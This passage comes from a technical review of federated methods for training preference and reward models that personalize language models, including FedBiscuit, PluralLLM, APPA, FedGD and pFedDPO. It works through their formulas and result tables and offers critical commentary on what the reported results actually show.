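where the sums run over the clients from group u that took part in the round. Wu and colleagues chose this formula because the number of clients per group changes from round to round. It avoids the swings in size that their FedBis formula allows, but it makes very small steps. With 200 equally weighted clients, ten per round and three selectors, about 3.3 clients update each selector, so their weights add up to 0.017. The selector moves 1.7% of the way toward its clients' average. Over the 350 rounds that remain after the warm-up, this adds up to roughly six rounds of ordinary averaging, compared with 50 for each selector in the warm-up. If the code follows the printed formula, the groups can hardly have pulled the selectors apart. The algorithm's list of inputs includes a server learning rate that does not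 appear in the formula, so the code may take larger steps.

### Did the groups help?

In the question-answering test, Wu and colleagues divided the Reddit questions among the 200 simulated clients by topic, so that each client had a different mixture of 18 subject areas and no two clients shared a question. Readers of different forums may favor different styles, but no two clients can disagree about the same pair of answers, so the test does not contain the conflict that grouping is supposed to solve.

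The test uses 805 instructions from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The table gives win rates in percent, corrected for answer length.

| Language model | Server's prompts | FedBis | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | FedBiscuit, 5 selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Reddit, 2 responses each | 3.85 ± 0.25 | 3.70 ± 0.24 | 3.98 ± 0.24 |
| Gemma-2B | Reddit, 4 responses each | 3.66 ± 0.25 | 4.14 ± 0.27 | 3.80 ± 0.27 |
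| Gemma-2B | Safety prompts | 4.58 ± 0.30 | 4.03 ± 0.28 | 3.85 ± 0.27 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Reddit, 2 responses each | 5.06 ± 0.30 | 5.04 ± 0.31 | 5.42 ± 0.32 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Reddit, 4 responses each | 5.08 ± 0.31 | 5.34 ± 0.32 | 4.81 ± 0.28 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Safety prompts | 5.25 ± 0.32 | 5.63 ± 0.34 | 5.42 ± 0.35 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that FedBiscuit is the better method for question answering, but it scored higher than FedBis in only seven of the twelve comparisons, about what chance would produce. The error ranges overlap in all but one comparison, which FedBis won (4.58% against 3.85%). FedBiscuit's best result, 5.63%, is ahead of FedBis by the equivalent of three instructions out of 805.

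On summarization, FedBis usually beat FedBiscuit. With 0.5-billion-weight selectors, Gemma's win rate was 86.69% with FedBis, 78.45% with FedBiscuit using three selectors, and 73.97% with FedBiscuit using five. FedBis also won with the 7-billion-weight selector, by smaller margins. With the 2-billion-weight selector, FedBiscuit won, by about 6 points on Gemma.

Wu and colleagues point out that the annotators in this test had coordinated their standards, so they disagreed little. That explains why grouping did not help, but not why it lowered the score by up to 13 points. One possible reason is that each selector gets less training. With five selectors, the warm-up takes 250 of the 500 rounds, and afterwards an average of one client per round trains each selector. But that would not explain why grouping helped the 2-billion-weight selector. Both tests measure the general quality of answers,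 so neither shows whether grouping helped clients with unusual preferences.

### A predictor that reads the group's own answers

A shared model can make different predictions for different people if its input contains information about them. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) used this idea with groups of survey respondents as clients. Its data comes from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, which record the share of each group that chose each answer to questions on topics such as politics, religion and technology.

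The clients train a small transformer to predict these shares for a new question, given one group's answers to other questions. Because the input includes those answers, the same weights can produce opposite predictions for two groups with opposite opinions. In the humor example, the input would include the fourth user's earlier choices of plain replies, so averaging the weights would not have to cancel out anyone's preference.

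In the simulation, 60% of the groups trained the predictor with FedAvg and the other 40% served as a test. Every training group took part in all 1,300 rounds. Srewa and colleagues report about 4% better agreement with the unseen groups than centralized training achieved, and almost identical fairness across groups, averaged over four runs. They also report 46% faster convergence, since the federated version came close to its final loss after 634 rounds and the centralized one after 1,180 passes over the data. But each round included six local passes, so the federated version needed about 3,800 passes, roughly three times as many. FedAvg weighted the groups by dataset size, and the method gave no extra weight to a group that the predictor served badly.

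### Raising the weight of badly served groups

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), by the same researchers, then uses these predictors as reward models. The language model stays on the server, and the clients are countries. The model reads a survey question, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, and estimates how a typical group would divide over the answers. In a second task, it ranks the answers by popularity. The server sends the model's output to every country, each country's predictor scores it, and the server combines the scores into one reward for PPO. During this stage, the clients and the server exchange only text and scores, not model weights.

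The server can combine the scores in several ways. The mean treats all groups equally, the minimum counts only the worst-served group, and the maximum counts only the best-served one. Srewa and colleagues added a rule that keeps a running record h_g of how well the model has served group g so far, and calculates a weight from it:

$$\alpha_g = \frac{\exp\big((1-h_g)/T\big)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\big((1-h_{g'})/T\big)}, \qquad T = 0.1.$$

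A low record gives a high weight. If r_g is group g's current score and N is the number of groups, the reward for the language model is

$$R = \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g \exp(\alpha_g r_g)\Big).$$

Suppose the first group's record and current score are both 0.9, and the second group's are both 0.7. Their weights are then 0.12 and 0.88, and a small improvement in the second group's score raises R about twelve times as much as an equal improvement in the first's. The second group's weight falls again as its record improves. With dozens of groups, each weight is small and the formula comes close to an ordinary weighted mean.

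The server uses this rule only when the groups' scores are far enough apart. It measures the spread with a fairness index, which is the average over questions of 1/(1 + (s/m)²), where m is the mean of the groups' scores and s is their standard deviation. The index is 1 when the groups score the same. In this first version, the server took the plain mean whenever the index was 0.9 or more. With two groups, the index drops below 0.9 only if one group scores less than half as much as the other, so the server would still take the plain mean if the groups scored 0.9 and 0.7.

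That threshold probably explains why the adaptive rule and the plain mean gave the same results when Srewa and colleagues trained on two of the main measures. The index was already 0.97 or 0.98 on those measures before the reinforcement learning began, so the adaptive rule may never have switched on. On the ranking task, they write that the worst-served group scored highest under the adaptive rule, at 0.61, but in their table 0.61 is the average over all groups. The worst-served group scored 0.45, compared with 0.47 under the plain mean. In another of their ranking runs, the maximum rule, which counts only the best-served group, produced the best score for the worst-served group. Either the countries' preferences weren't very opposed in that run, or the differences between the rules are mostly noise.

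### APPA and the worst-served group

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) raised the threshold to 0.99 in *APPA*. With two groups, the adaptive rule now switches on when one group's score is less than about 82% of the other's, so it would act on scores of 0.9 and 0.7. The record is a moving average that gives 80% weight to its old value and 20% to the latest scores. They tested the method on the Pew questions (GlobalQA), with countries as clients, and on OpinionQA, a set of American surveys, with demographic groups such as Protestants, Republicans or people from the South as clients. The language models had 0.6 billion to 3 billion weights.

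The ranking task shows the largest differences. Its Borda score gives credit for each answer in the right position, with more for the top positions. With four answers, placing only the most popular one correctly earns 0.4, and a perfect ranking earns 1. Each table cell gives the average score across groups, followed by the score of the worst-served group.

| Survey | Language model | Before training | Mean | Minimum | APPA |
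|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA | Gemma-2-2B | 0.461 / 0.434 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| GlobalQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.363 / 0.351 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| GlobalQA | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.326 / 0.277 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| OpinionQA | Gemma-2-2B | 0.383 / 0.255 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| OpinionQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.364 / 0.231 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
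| OpinionQA | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.334 / 0.218 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The worst-served group did better under APPA than under the mean in all six cases. Srewa and colleagues report a gain of up to 28%, which matches the first row, where the worst group scored 0.461 under APPA and 0.359 under the mean. But that group scored 0.434 with the untrained model, so APPA improved its score by 0.027, and most of the 28% comes from avoiding the harm done by training with the mean. On OpinionQA, APPA's gains over the mean were between 0.006 and 0.020, and for two of the three models the worst group did slightly better under the minimum rule than under APPA.

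APPA reduced the average slightly or not at all. Its average was lower than the mean rule's in only one row (0.503 against 0.518). On the other task, estimating how groups divide over the answers, Gemma's worst-group score on GlobalQA rose from 0.812 to 0.843 and its average from 0.839 to 0.861. APPA's clearest loss was on OpinionQA with the smallest model, where it averaged 0.780 and the minimum rule averaged 0.823.

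APPA's improvement in the average score is surprising, because the mean rule optimizes that score directly and should not lose to a rule that favors some groups if both runs train to completion. The minimum rule likewise targets the worst-served group's score and should not lose to APPA on it. Either the runs stopped well short of their best results, in which case APPA may be easier to train with, or a good part of the differences is due to chance. The tables give a single figure for each setting, without error ranges.

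The fairness index is even harder to interpret. On the task of estimating GlobalQA answers, it is almost exactly 0.03 higher under the minimum rule than under the mean in eight of nine comparisons, across different models and measures. Separate training runs rarely differ by a constant, and Srewa and colleagues do not explain this pattern. The scores of the worst-served group are a better guide to what the method does.

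Those scores also depend on the PluralLLM predictors, which supply both the training reward and the test target. A country's real survey answers enter only through its predictor. If the predictor is inaccurate for a small country, the adaptive rule will optimize for the wrong preferences, and the test will count that as success.

### What no weighting can give a minority user

In the survey tests, the groups mostly wanted similar things. The gap between the average and the worst-served country on GlobalQA was only about 0.03 when the model estimated answers, and Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the Pew data may make agreement between groups relatively easy. In the humor example, helping one user hurts the others much more. If the fourth user's share of the average is q, the shared weight is 2(1 − q) − 2q = 2 − 4q. The fourth user still gets jokes when q is below one half, and the other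 three users get plain replies they don't want when it is above one half. At exactly one half, the model scores both kinds of reply equally, and everyone gets the reply they like about half of the time. This raises the worst-served user's agreement from 12% to 50% but lowers the average from 69% to 50%.

Grouping users also hides disagreement within each group. If half of a country favors one answer and half favors another, a model that estimates an even split describes the country accurately. That works for a survey, but a user who asks for advice gets one reply, which half of the country would dislike. The adaptive rule cannot detect this because it uses only the group's score. Someone also has to define the groups in advance, and a user whose taste does not follow nationality, religion or income gains nothing when any of those groups gets more weight.

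FedBiscuit and APPA both produce one language model for all users. They can change whose preferences that model follows and how closely, but it will still give the same kind of reply to someone who loves jokes and someone who hates them. The fourth user can get plain replies while the other three keep getting jokes only if the model receives some information about that user or the user's device has a model with different weights.

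## Is a shared starting point better for each user than a model of their group?

The simplest way to give each device its own weights is a personalization phase, in which the device trains locally after the last round. In simulations, Kim and colleagues found that a model averaged over all users can be a better starting point for this phase than one trained only on people with similar tastes, even when the averaged model predicts no better than chance before local training. They were testing the assumption that a group model is the better start when users disagree, since a user who dislikes jokes, for example, would begin with a model that already ranks plain replies first.

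*FedBABU* (2021) argued that, for image classification, averaging followed by local training does better than more elaborate personalized methods. That result may not carry over to preference models, because two users can give the same pair of replies opposite labels, whereas people who label photographs agree on what a cat is.

### Forty simulated users and thirty-four real ones

Kim and colleagues built their main dataset so that they knew what every user liked. They collected 52,000 prompts and had GPT-4o-mini write two replies to each. For half of the prompts, one reply was elementary and the other was at PhD level. For the other half, one reply was humorous and the other was not. Each of 40 simulated clients received 650 pairs of each type and followed one fixed rule, such as always choosing elementary over PhD-level replies and humorous over serious ones. The possible combinations of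 these preferences give four groups, with ten clients each in the balanced version of the data.

Their real data came from the same Reddit summaries that Wu and colleagues used. They kept 34 human annotators, who had made 144,502 comparisons in total, or about 4,250 each. Nobody knows which groups these annotators fall into, if any. In both datasets, they set aside 50 of each client's pairs for testing and 50 for validation.

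The clients trained a rank-8 adapter on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. Kim and colleagues reused Wu and colleagues' binary selector and treated its two output numbers as the scores of the two replies, so their "reward model" is strictly a selector. In each round, five clients took 30 training steps on batches of 16 pairs. Over 200 rounds, each simulated client took part about 25 times and went through its 1,200 training pairs about ten times, which is far more training than a phone could do.

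### An average that starts at 50%

With balanced groups, they compared three starting points: an ordinary FedAvg model, a single model trained centrally on everyone's pooled pairs, and a set of four models, each trained centrally on the pairs of one true group. A company could not build the group models in practice because it would not know the groups, so these models show how well grouping could work at best.

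Before any local training, the group models ranked 92.20% of the test pairs correctly and the FedAvg model 50.40%. After ten local steps, the FedAvg model reached 93.45%, while the group models fell to 91.45%. The pooled model improved only from 50.45% to 52.15%.

Kim and colleagues explain this by separating two things a reward model must learn. It must detect how two replies differ and decide which one to prefer. All 40 clients need the same detector for reading level, whichever level they like. Averaging therefore strengthens the detector, while the clients' opposite preferences cancel out.

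This can happen even in a reward model with two parameters, d and s. Let d be how strongly the model registers the difference in reading level and s be which level it favors, so that the elementary reply scores d × s higher than the PhD-level one. The model starts with d = 1 and s = 0. Client A always prefers the elementary reply and client B the PhD-level one. With a step size of 1, the first local step moves s to +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. It leaves d unchanged, because d has no effect while s is zero. If the server averaged now, the model would return to its starting values. A second step moves s to +0.88 for A and −0.88 for B, and raises d to 1.19 for both. The average is then d = 1.19 and s = 0.

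Over many rounds, d keeps growing and s stays at zero. A client that starts its personalization phase with d = 3 gets a lead of 4.5 for its preferred reply after one step, compared with 0.5 if it starts with d = 1.

The example also shows why clients must take more than one step before they report. *FedAvg with Fine Tuning* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for linear regression, where each client's target depends on a few features that all clients share but weight differently. FedAvg with at least two local steps finds the shared features, and does so faster the more evenly the clients' weights differ. With one local step, it can fail no matter how many rounds it runs. The proof assumes that each client can compute exact gradients, as if it had unlimited data, so it does not cover a phone with thirty pairs. But it suggests that thirty pairs might help a lot,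 because a client that already has the shared features needs only enough data to fit its few weights.

Kim and colleagues' results fit this theory. FedAvg's advantage over the pooled model grew as they increased the number of local steps per round from 1 to 30. With a learning rate ten times smaller, most of the advantage disappeared.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), which does not use federated learning, builds the same assumption into its model. All users share a set of response features, and each user has a short list of weights on those features.

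### Margins, flatness and headroom

Kim and colleagues used three measurements to find out why the FedAvg model adapts so quickly.

The **reward margin** of a pair is the preferred reply's score minus the other reply's, so it is positive when the model ranks the pair correctly.

The **gradient quotient** measures how much the gradient changes after one training step. If g is the gradient for one adapter weight before the step and g′ is the gradient after it, the quotient is the average of |g′/g − 1| over the weights. A weight whose gradient goes from 2.0 to 1.8 contributes 0.1, and one whose gradient flips from 2.0 to −0.2 contributes 1.1. A low value means that the loss has little curvature, so successive steps move in the same direction and add up. Dauphin and Schoenholz devised the measure in 2019 to find good initial weights, as *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training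 in Lifelong Learning* (2021) recounts.

**Headroom** is an estimate of how much one training step on a client's own pairs would change the margin of a held-out pair. If it is positive, the step helps with a choice the model has not seen.

| Starting point, balanced groups | Mean margin on correct pairs | Mean margin on wrong pairs | Gradient quotient | Wrong pairs with positive headroom | Wrong pairs corrected in 10 steps |
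|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | +16.00 | −15.77 | 1.14 | 62.02% | 21.49% |
| Group models | +22.88 | −12.39 | 0.86 | 59.51% | 25.77% |
| FedAvg model | +2.38 | −2.34 | 0.10 | 96.00% | 91.99% |

The FedAvg model does not strongly favor either side. Its margins on the examples it gets wrong are small, its gradients barely change from step to step, and local training corrects nearly all of its errors. The group models are so confident that ten steps of local training correct only a quarter of theirs.

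Kim and colleagues attribute the quick adaptation to the flat loss, but the small margins alone may explain it. They trained with AdamW, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, however large the gradient is. At their learning rate of 0.00001, ten steps move a weight by about 0.0001. That may be enough to turn a margin of −2 positive but not one of −12. They could have distinguished between the two explanations by stopping the group models' training earlier, while the margins were still small.

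The pooled model's large margins also need explaining. When users are evenly divided, the best single margin is zero, about where the FedAvg model ended up, whereas a margin of 16 means near certainty. Each of the 40 clients had 650 pairs per question, which adds up to exactly the 26,000 prompts on that question, so each prompt apparently went to only one client. The pooled model could then have lowered its training loss by memorizing the choice made on each prompt, which would make it confident but wrong about half the time on new prompts. Kim and colleagues instead blame the conflicting labels within each training batch. Under either explanation, the pooled model is a weak baseline, and the comparison that matters is with the group models.

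### Unequal groups

The cancellation depends on the opposing sides being about equally strong. Kim and colleagues also used the uneven groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5, where the elementary side outnumbers the PhD-level side by three to one. After 200 rounds, the FedAvg model's accuracy was 61.80%, and after ten local steps it was 61.75%. Its average margin on wrong pairs was −27.02. Headroom was positive for 97% of those pairs, so local training pushed them in the right direction, but ten steps corrected only 2% of them.

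They then changed only how the server picks clients. In each round, it drew one client from every true group and a fifth client at random. The model started at 54.95% and reached 92.35% after ten steps, with every group above 90%.

The explanation Kim and colleagues give, that the majority had shifted the model toward its own preferences, is incomplete. Even in this version of the data, clients were evenly split on humor, 20 against 20. Yet the FedAvg model agreed with the group that liked elementary and humorous replies on 98% of its pairs, so it must have ranked nearly every humorous reply first. The model therefore started with about half of the pairs wrong for the 15 clients who liked elementary but serious replies, and they too adapted slowly, although they belonged to one of the large groups.

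The random choice of clients may have contributed. Five clients cannot split evenly on any question, so every round pushes the shared model toward one side. A random draw can pick five clients who all prefer humor, while drawing one client from each group limits the imbalance to three against two. Balanced sampling may therefore help by making the rounds more even, as well as by giving small groups more weight.

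Kim (2026), the study's first author, tested unequal groups in a doctoral thesis, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*. The groups had 5, 15, 15 and 5 clients, arranged so that reading level and humor each still divided the clients 20 to 20. A single FedAvg model gave the best personalized accuracy without balanced sampling. This suggests that the shared model needs balance on each question that divides the users, and that unequal group sizes matter only when they upset that balance.

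### How FedGD finds the groups

A company does not know its users' groups, so Kim and colleagues propose FedGD (federated learning with group debiasing), which discovers them during training. It uses half of its rounds to find the groups and half to train the model that clients receive.

1. **Finding the groups.** The server keeps several trial models, four by default, and assigns each client to one at random. In each round, it samples clients evenly across the current groups, and each of them trains its group's trial model. To smooth out the effect of who happened to take part, the server averages all the models returned for a group since the last regrouping and moves the trial model 60% of the way toward that average. Every 20 rounds, the clients regroup by validation loss, as in FedBiscuit. The server then resets the trial models to a common reference model, an unweighted average of the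 models that clients return, so that no trial model carries over what it learned from former members.
2. **Training the shared model.** The server freezes the groups, discards the trial models and starts a fresh adapter. It again samples evenly across the groups. When it combines the results, it weights clients by their number of pairs within each group but counts every group equally, which also gives a small group of malicious clients more influence than its size warrants.
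3. **Personalization.** Every client downloads the shared model and trains it on its own pairs.

The groups can form from a random start because each trial model leans toward whichever taste happens to be more common among its clients. Clients who share that taste join the model's group at the next regrouping, which strengthens the lean. In the simulation, the groups settled by round 100 when their sizes were unequal and by round 140 when they were equal, and they matched the true groups exactly.

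The fresh adapter matters because the reference model has trained on unstable groups. When Kim and colleagues continued training from the reference model instead, accuracy after ten local steps fell from 94.55% to 87.95% with balanced groups and from 92.35% to 91.00% with unequal groups.

FedGD also worked with the wrong number of trial models. With two, it grouped clients by reading level, ignoring humor, and still reached 91.00% on the unequal groups. With three, it reached 92.80%. Two groups were enough to restore the balance because the clients' uneven split was in reading level.

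FedGD sends one model to each client in a round, as FedAvg does, but regrouping adds traffic. It regroups ten times in a 400-round run, each time sending four trial models to all 40 clients. This takes 1,600 downloads, in addition to the 2,000 that the rounds need. As with FedBiscuit, every client also has to be reachable at each regrouping.

### What longer training changes

The plain FedAvg results above come from 200 rounds. Kim and colleagues then ran all the methods for 400 rounds, with FedGD using the first 200 for its groups. The table gives accuracy in percent after 10 and 80 local steps.

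| Starting point | Balanced, 10 steps | Balanced, 80 steps | Unequal, 10 steps | Unequal, 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (local-only training) | 49.95 | 58.05 | 51.30 | 58.70 |
| Group models | 92.15 | 91.60 | 91.70 | 91.60 |
| FedAvg | 92.45 | 94.70 | 90.55 | 93.80 |
| FedGD | 94.55 | 94.30 | 92.35 | 93.75 |

Training plain FedAvg on unequal groups for twice as long was enough to raise its score after ten local steps from 61.75% to 90.55%. Kim and colleagues therefore write that imbalance slows learning but doesn't prevent it. FedGD adapts faster on the device, which may matter on a phone with little power to spare, but after 80 local steps FedAvg scored slightly higher on both versions of the data.

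The advantage of FedAvg over the group models also depends on the number of training steps. With balanced groups, the gap after ten steps shrank from 2 points to 0.3 (6 of the 2,000 test pairs), but after 80 steps it was 3.1 points. A shared start is therefore at least as good as a group model here, and better for a device that can train for more steps.

Kim and colleagues also tested federated group models using FedBiscuit, which reached only 66.90% on the balanced data after ten steps. This is weak evidence against grouping because FedBiscuit's averaging formula changes each model so little per round. Kim's thesis makes a fairer comparison, using ordinary FedAvg inside each true group and dividing the rounds among the groups so that each client does as much work as it would for a single model. The group models were better before local training, but the single model overtook them after a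 few local steps.

These simulations suit a shared starting point unusually well, because two yes-or-no facts describe each simulated user completely and the detectors for both are the same for everyone. Each user also had 1,200 training pairs. Someone who has made only two or three choices might do better with a group model, which is right 92% of the time without any local training, if those choices are enough to identify the group. Kim and colleagues did not vary the number of pairs per user.

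### Real annotators, and training alone

On the 34 real annotators, with Qwen2-0.5B, the differences are much smaller. After 400 rounds and 240 local steps, FedGD reached 64.41%, plain FedAvg 63.00% and local-only training 54.59%. The test set had 34 × 50 = 1,700 pairs, so FedGD's lead over FedAvg is 24 pairs in a single run.

Accuracy varied widely between annotators, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points for FedGD and 9.1 for FedAvg. Fifty test pairs are too few to measure one person's accuracy well. If every annotator's model had a true accuracy of 64%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.8 points. The FedGD figure therefore doesn't show whether the method serves some annotators better than others.

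Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models.

| Method | Qwen2-0.5B | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only training | 54.59% | 61.12% | 67.71% |
| Pooled model, then local training | 61.00% | 64.53% | 66.41% |
| FedAvg, then local training | 63.00% | 68.53% | 71.47% |
| FedGD, then local training | 64.41% | 70.29% | 72.35% |

FedGD led plain FedAvg by 0.9 to 1.8 points in all three comparisons. This consistency is some evidence that FedGD is better, though the same annotators took part each time.

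Most of the benefit came from the shared model rather than from personalization. With Gemma, the FedAvg model scored 71.29% before any local training, and 240 local steps added 0.18 points. FedGD started at 70.29% and gained 2.06 points. The simulated users, by contrast, began at 50% and gained more than 40 points. Because the annotators had coordinated their standards, the test provides little evidence about users with opposite tastes.

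Federation's lead over training alone narrowed from 9.8 points with the smallest model to 4.6 with Gemma. A stronger pretrained model is already better at judging summaries, so a client gains less from training with others. Sharing would help less with larger models if that trend continued, but three models from two families are too few to establish it.

The comparison also favors federation in a way that Kim and colleagues do not discuss. Local-only training got 240 steps, which is less than one pass over the average annotator's pairs. In the federated runs, the average client took about 1,760 steps during the rounds and another 240 for personalization. A device that trains alone can also take 2,000 steps, without a network connection. The local-only models were still improving when the test ended, going from 52.12% after 80 steps to 54.59% after 240 with Qwen2-0.5B. Longer training might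 have closed part of the gap, or the models might have started to memorize their own user's pairs.

A reward model trained only on one user's data should do worse when that user has few preference pairs, which is the normal case on a phone. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) offers some evidence from outside federated learning. It compared separate reward models for each user with a method that learns a structure common to all users and fits only a small part to each new one. The separate models did poorly because they could not use what users have in common. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the shared-structure method predicted that user's choices 10 to 15% better than a single model for everyone.

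## Can each user keep a private part of the model?

A personalization phase begins only after the rounds end, and until then all clients train the same weights. Two designs from 2026 give each client its own part from the first round. pFedDPO gives each client a LoRA adapter that never leaves the device. FedVPA-GP gives each client a vector of 32 numbers that describes the user's taste and adjusts a shared binary selector, but the server receives a copy of the vector. Researchers have tested both designs only in simulation, on public datasets and with small models.

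### A shared base and a private adapter

In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) split each client's language model into a base, which all clients share, and an adapter, which belongs to one client. Ordinary LoRA freezes the base, but here both parts train on the DPO loss. One round of pFedDPO has four steps:

1. The server sends the current base to the clients it has picked.
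2. Each client adds its own adapter from local storage and takes a few DPO steps that change both parts.
3. The client uploads the change in the base and puts the adapter back into storage.
4. The server adds the unweighted average of the changes to the base.

The four users from the humor example show how training splits a preference between the shared and private parts of the model. Let w be the shared weight on humor and aᵢ user i's private weight, so the model on user i's device uses w + aᵢ. Both start at zero. Each gradient step changes a device's copy of w and its aᵢ by the same amount, so after the copies are averaged, w equals the mean of the four private weights. Training settles when each sum matches its user's taste, which is +2 for three users and −2 for the fourth. This happens at w = 0.5, with private weights of +1.5 for the three and −2.5 for the fourth. The fourth user then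 gets plain replies, while the other three still get humorous ones.

Jiang and Sarkar keep each client's adapter private for two reasons. If the server averaged the adapters along with the base, they would have to capture both what clients have in common and how they differ, and averaging would dilute the differences. An adapter trained on someone's choices can also reveal those choices. The drawback is that clients upload changes to the whole base, which is far larger than an adapter.

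The design also relies on clients taking part in multiple rounds. A phone that joins only one round trains its adapter for just a few steps, so most of its personalization would have to happen after federated training ends.

### Gradient diversity

Jiang and Sarkar argue that private adapters make the shared part easier to train. Their proof extends an earlier one in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* by Jiang (2026), who analyzed plain FedDPO. Write fᵢ for client i's loss, f for the average loss over all N clients and θ for the shared weights. Gradient diversity measures how much the clients disagree about the direction in which θ should move:

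$$\kappa^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla f(\theta)-\nabla f_i(\theta)\big\|^2.$$

Suppose one user has a taste of +2 for humor, another has −2, and the shared weight is 0. The model gives the humorous reply a probability of 0.50, but the first user picks it 88% of the time and the second 12%. Their gradients are −0.38 and +0.38, which average to zero, and the diversity κ² is 0.145. With private weights of +2 and −2, the model on each device already matches its user, so both gradients on the shared weight are zero and κ² is zero.

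For real adapters, Fᵢ(θ) stands for client i's loss once its adapter is as good as it can be for the current base, and F for the average of these losses. The residual diversity κ²_eff has the same formula as κ², with F and Fᵢ in place of f and fᵢ. Let G be the expected squared length of the gradient of F, averaged over R rounds, and D the gap between the starting value of F and its lowest value. With E local steps and S clients per round, the bound is

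$$G \le \frac{2D}{\eta E R}+16L^2\eta^2E\,\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2+\frac{8L\eta\zeta^2}{S}\big(1+2L\eta E^2\big)+C\varepsilon_\phi.$$

Here η is the step size, ζ² the noise in the gradients, and L the rate at which the gradient of F can change. G shrinks as training approaches a point where small changes to the base no longer help. The first term falls with more rounds, and the noise term falls with more clients per round. The last term is the adapter bias, which arises because the adapters are never fully trained, so the clients send slightly wrong gradients for the base. In that term, ε_φ limits how large the adapters' own gradients may be, and C is a constant for which the proof gives no usable value. The FedDPO version has no adapter bias term, and it uses f instead of F and κ² instead of κ²_eff.

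pFedDPO therefore has the better bound when the drop in diversity, multiplied by 16L²η²E, exceeds Cε_φ. Jiang and Sarkar call the κ² term in FedDPO an irreducible floor, but it is one only for a fixed step size. Halving η cuts it to a quarter, whereas the adapter bias has no η in front of it. With small enough steps, FedDPO has the better bound. The bias term may also be large. As they state it, the limit ε_φ has to hold from the first local step, when the adapters are untrained and their gradients are presumably at their largest. The two bounds also concern different losses, so a smaller right-hand side does not by itself mean a better model.

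κ²_eff is also not always smaller than κ². An adapter can absorb disagreement only in the matrices it modifies. In the experiments, those were six attention matrices with 10.6 million of the model's 82 million weights, so a higher rank would not help the adapters absorb disagreement in the other 87%. Jiang and Sarkar show that, to a first approximation, the residual is smaller when the clients' adapters change the weights along the same directions. Separately trained adapters may not do this, and Jiang and Sarkar acknowledge that the residual otherwise has to be measured.

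The underlying theory covers a simple policy that applies a softmax to fixed features, not a transformer. Two of its results also conflict if taken literally. Jiang states that in some cases no algorithm can get the error below the order of Eκ²/S, but the upper bound for FedDPO goes to zero if the step size shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

### Five clients with 120 pairs each

Jiang and Sarkar ran their simulations with DistilGPT-2, a small language model, and two public datasets. The Stanford Human Preferences data (SHP) consists of pairs of Reddit comments that users ranked by voting. HH-RLHF contains pairs of assistant replies, from which paid workers chose the more helpful or the less harmful one. Five clients held 120 pairs each, cut to 64 tokens. In each of 80 rounds, all five clients took three local steps on batches of four pairs, for a total of eight passes over each client's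 data.

The table gives approximate values after the last round.

| | DPO on pooled pairs | FedDPO | pFedDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, gradient norm | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| SHP, training loss | 0.10, unstable | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| SHP, accuracy on training pairs | 75% | 82% | 80% |
| HH-RLHF, gradient norm | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 |
| HH-RLHF, accuracy on training pairs | 80% | 92% | 95% |

pFedDPO had the lowest gradient norm on both datasets, and its accuracy was close to that of FedDPO. On SHP, it was 2 points behind, or 12 of the 600 pairs. On HH-RLHF, it was 3 points ahead, but Jiang and Sarkar also report an average of 90 to 92% for the same setting, which would erase the lead. The pooled run is a weak baseline because it trained on 4 pairs per step, while the five clients together covered 20.

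All of these accuracies were measured on the pairs that the clients trained on. A model with 82 million weights can memorize 120 pairs, and a training loss of 0.06 suggests that it did. It is still unclear whether private adapters help a model predict choices outside its training data.

A small gradient norm does not show that the model predicts well either. In the example of two users with opposite preferences, the average gradient for the shared weight is zero before any training, although the model predicts each user's preferences no better than chance.

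The clients' preferences probably did not differ much. Jiang and Sarkar describe the clients as having different kinds of data, but they also list random partitioning as a limitation, and a random split gives every client roughly the same mixture. On SHP, the five clients' accuracies ranged from about 75% to 85%, which they interpret as a sign of differing preferences. But five samples of 120 pairs with the same true accuracy of 80% would typically span 8 or 9 points by chance.

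They also measured the diversity of the base gradients during pFedDPO training. It fell from about 1,500 to between 150 and 200 on SHP, and from about 900 to between 400 and 500 on HH-RLHF. They did not measure it for FedDPO, and gradients shrink as any model fits its data, so the fall could be ordinary training progress. They propose a better test, which is to compare the diversity at the same point in training with the adapters on and off.

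A comparison with FedDPO followed by a personalization phase is also missing. That method would give every client its own model without any private state during the rounds. Only testing both on held-out pairs from users with opposite tastes would show whether a private adapter is worth storing from the start.

### Other ways to divide a language model

In *FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), clients share the LoRA adapter, which pFedDPO keeps private. Each client freezes the pretrained model and trains a LoRA adapter, and the server averages the clients' LoRA adapters. Each client keeps three other parts on its device: the head, which is the last layer and turns the model's internal state into word probabilities; a small bottleneck adapter in front of the head; and a reward head that scores each response. In each round, a client trains the private parts with the LoRA adapter frozen,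 then trains the LoRA adapter with the private parts frozen.

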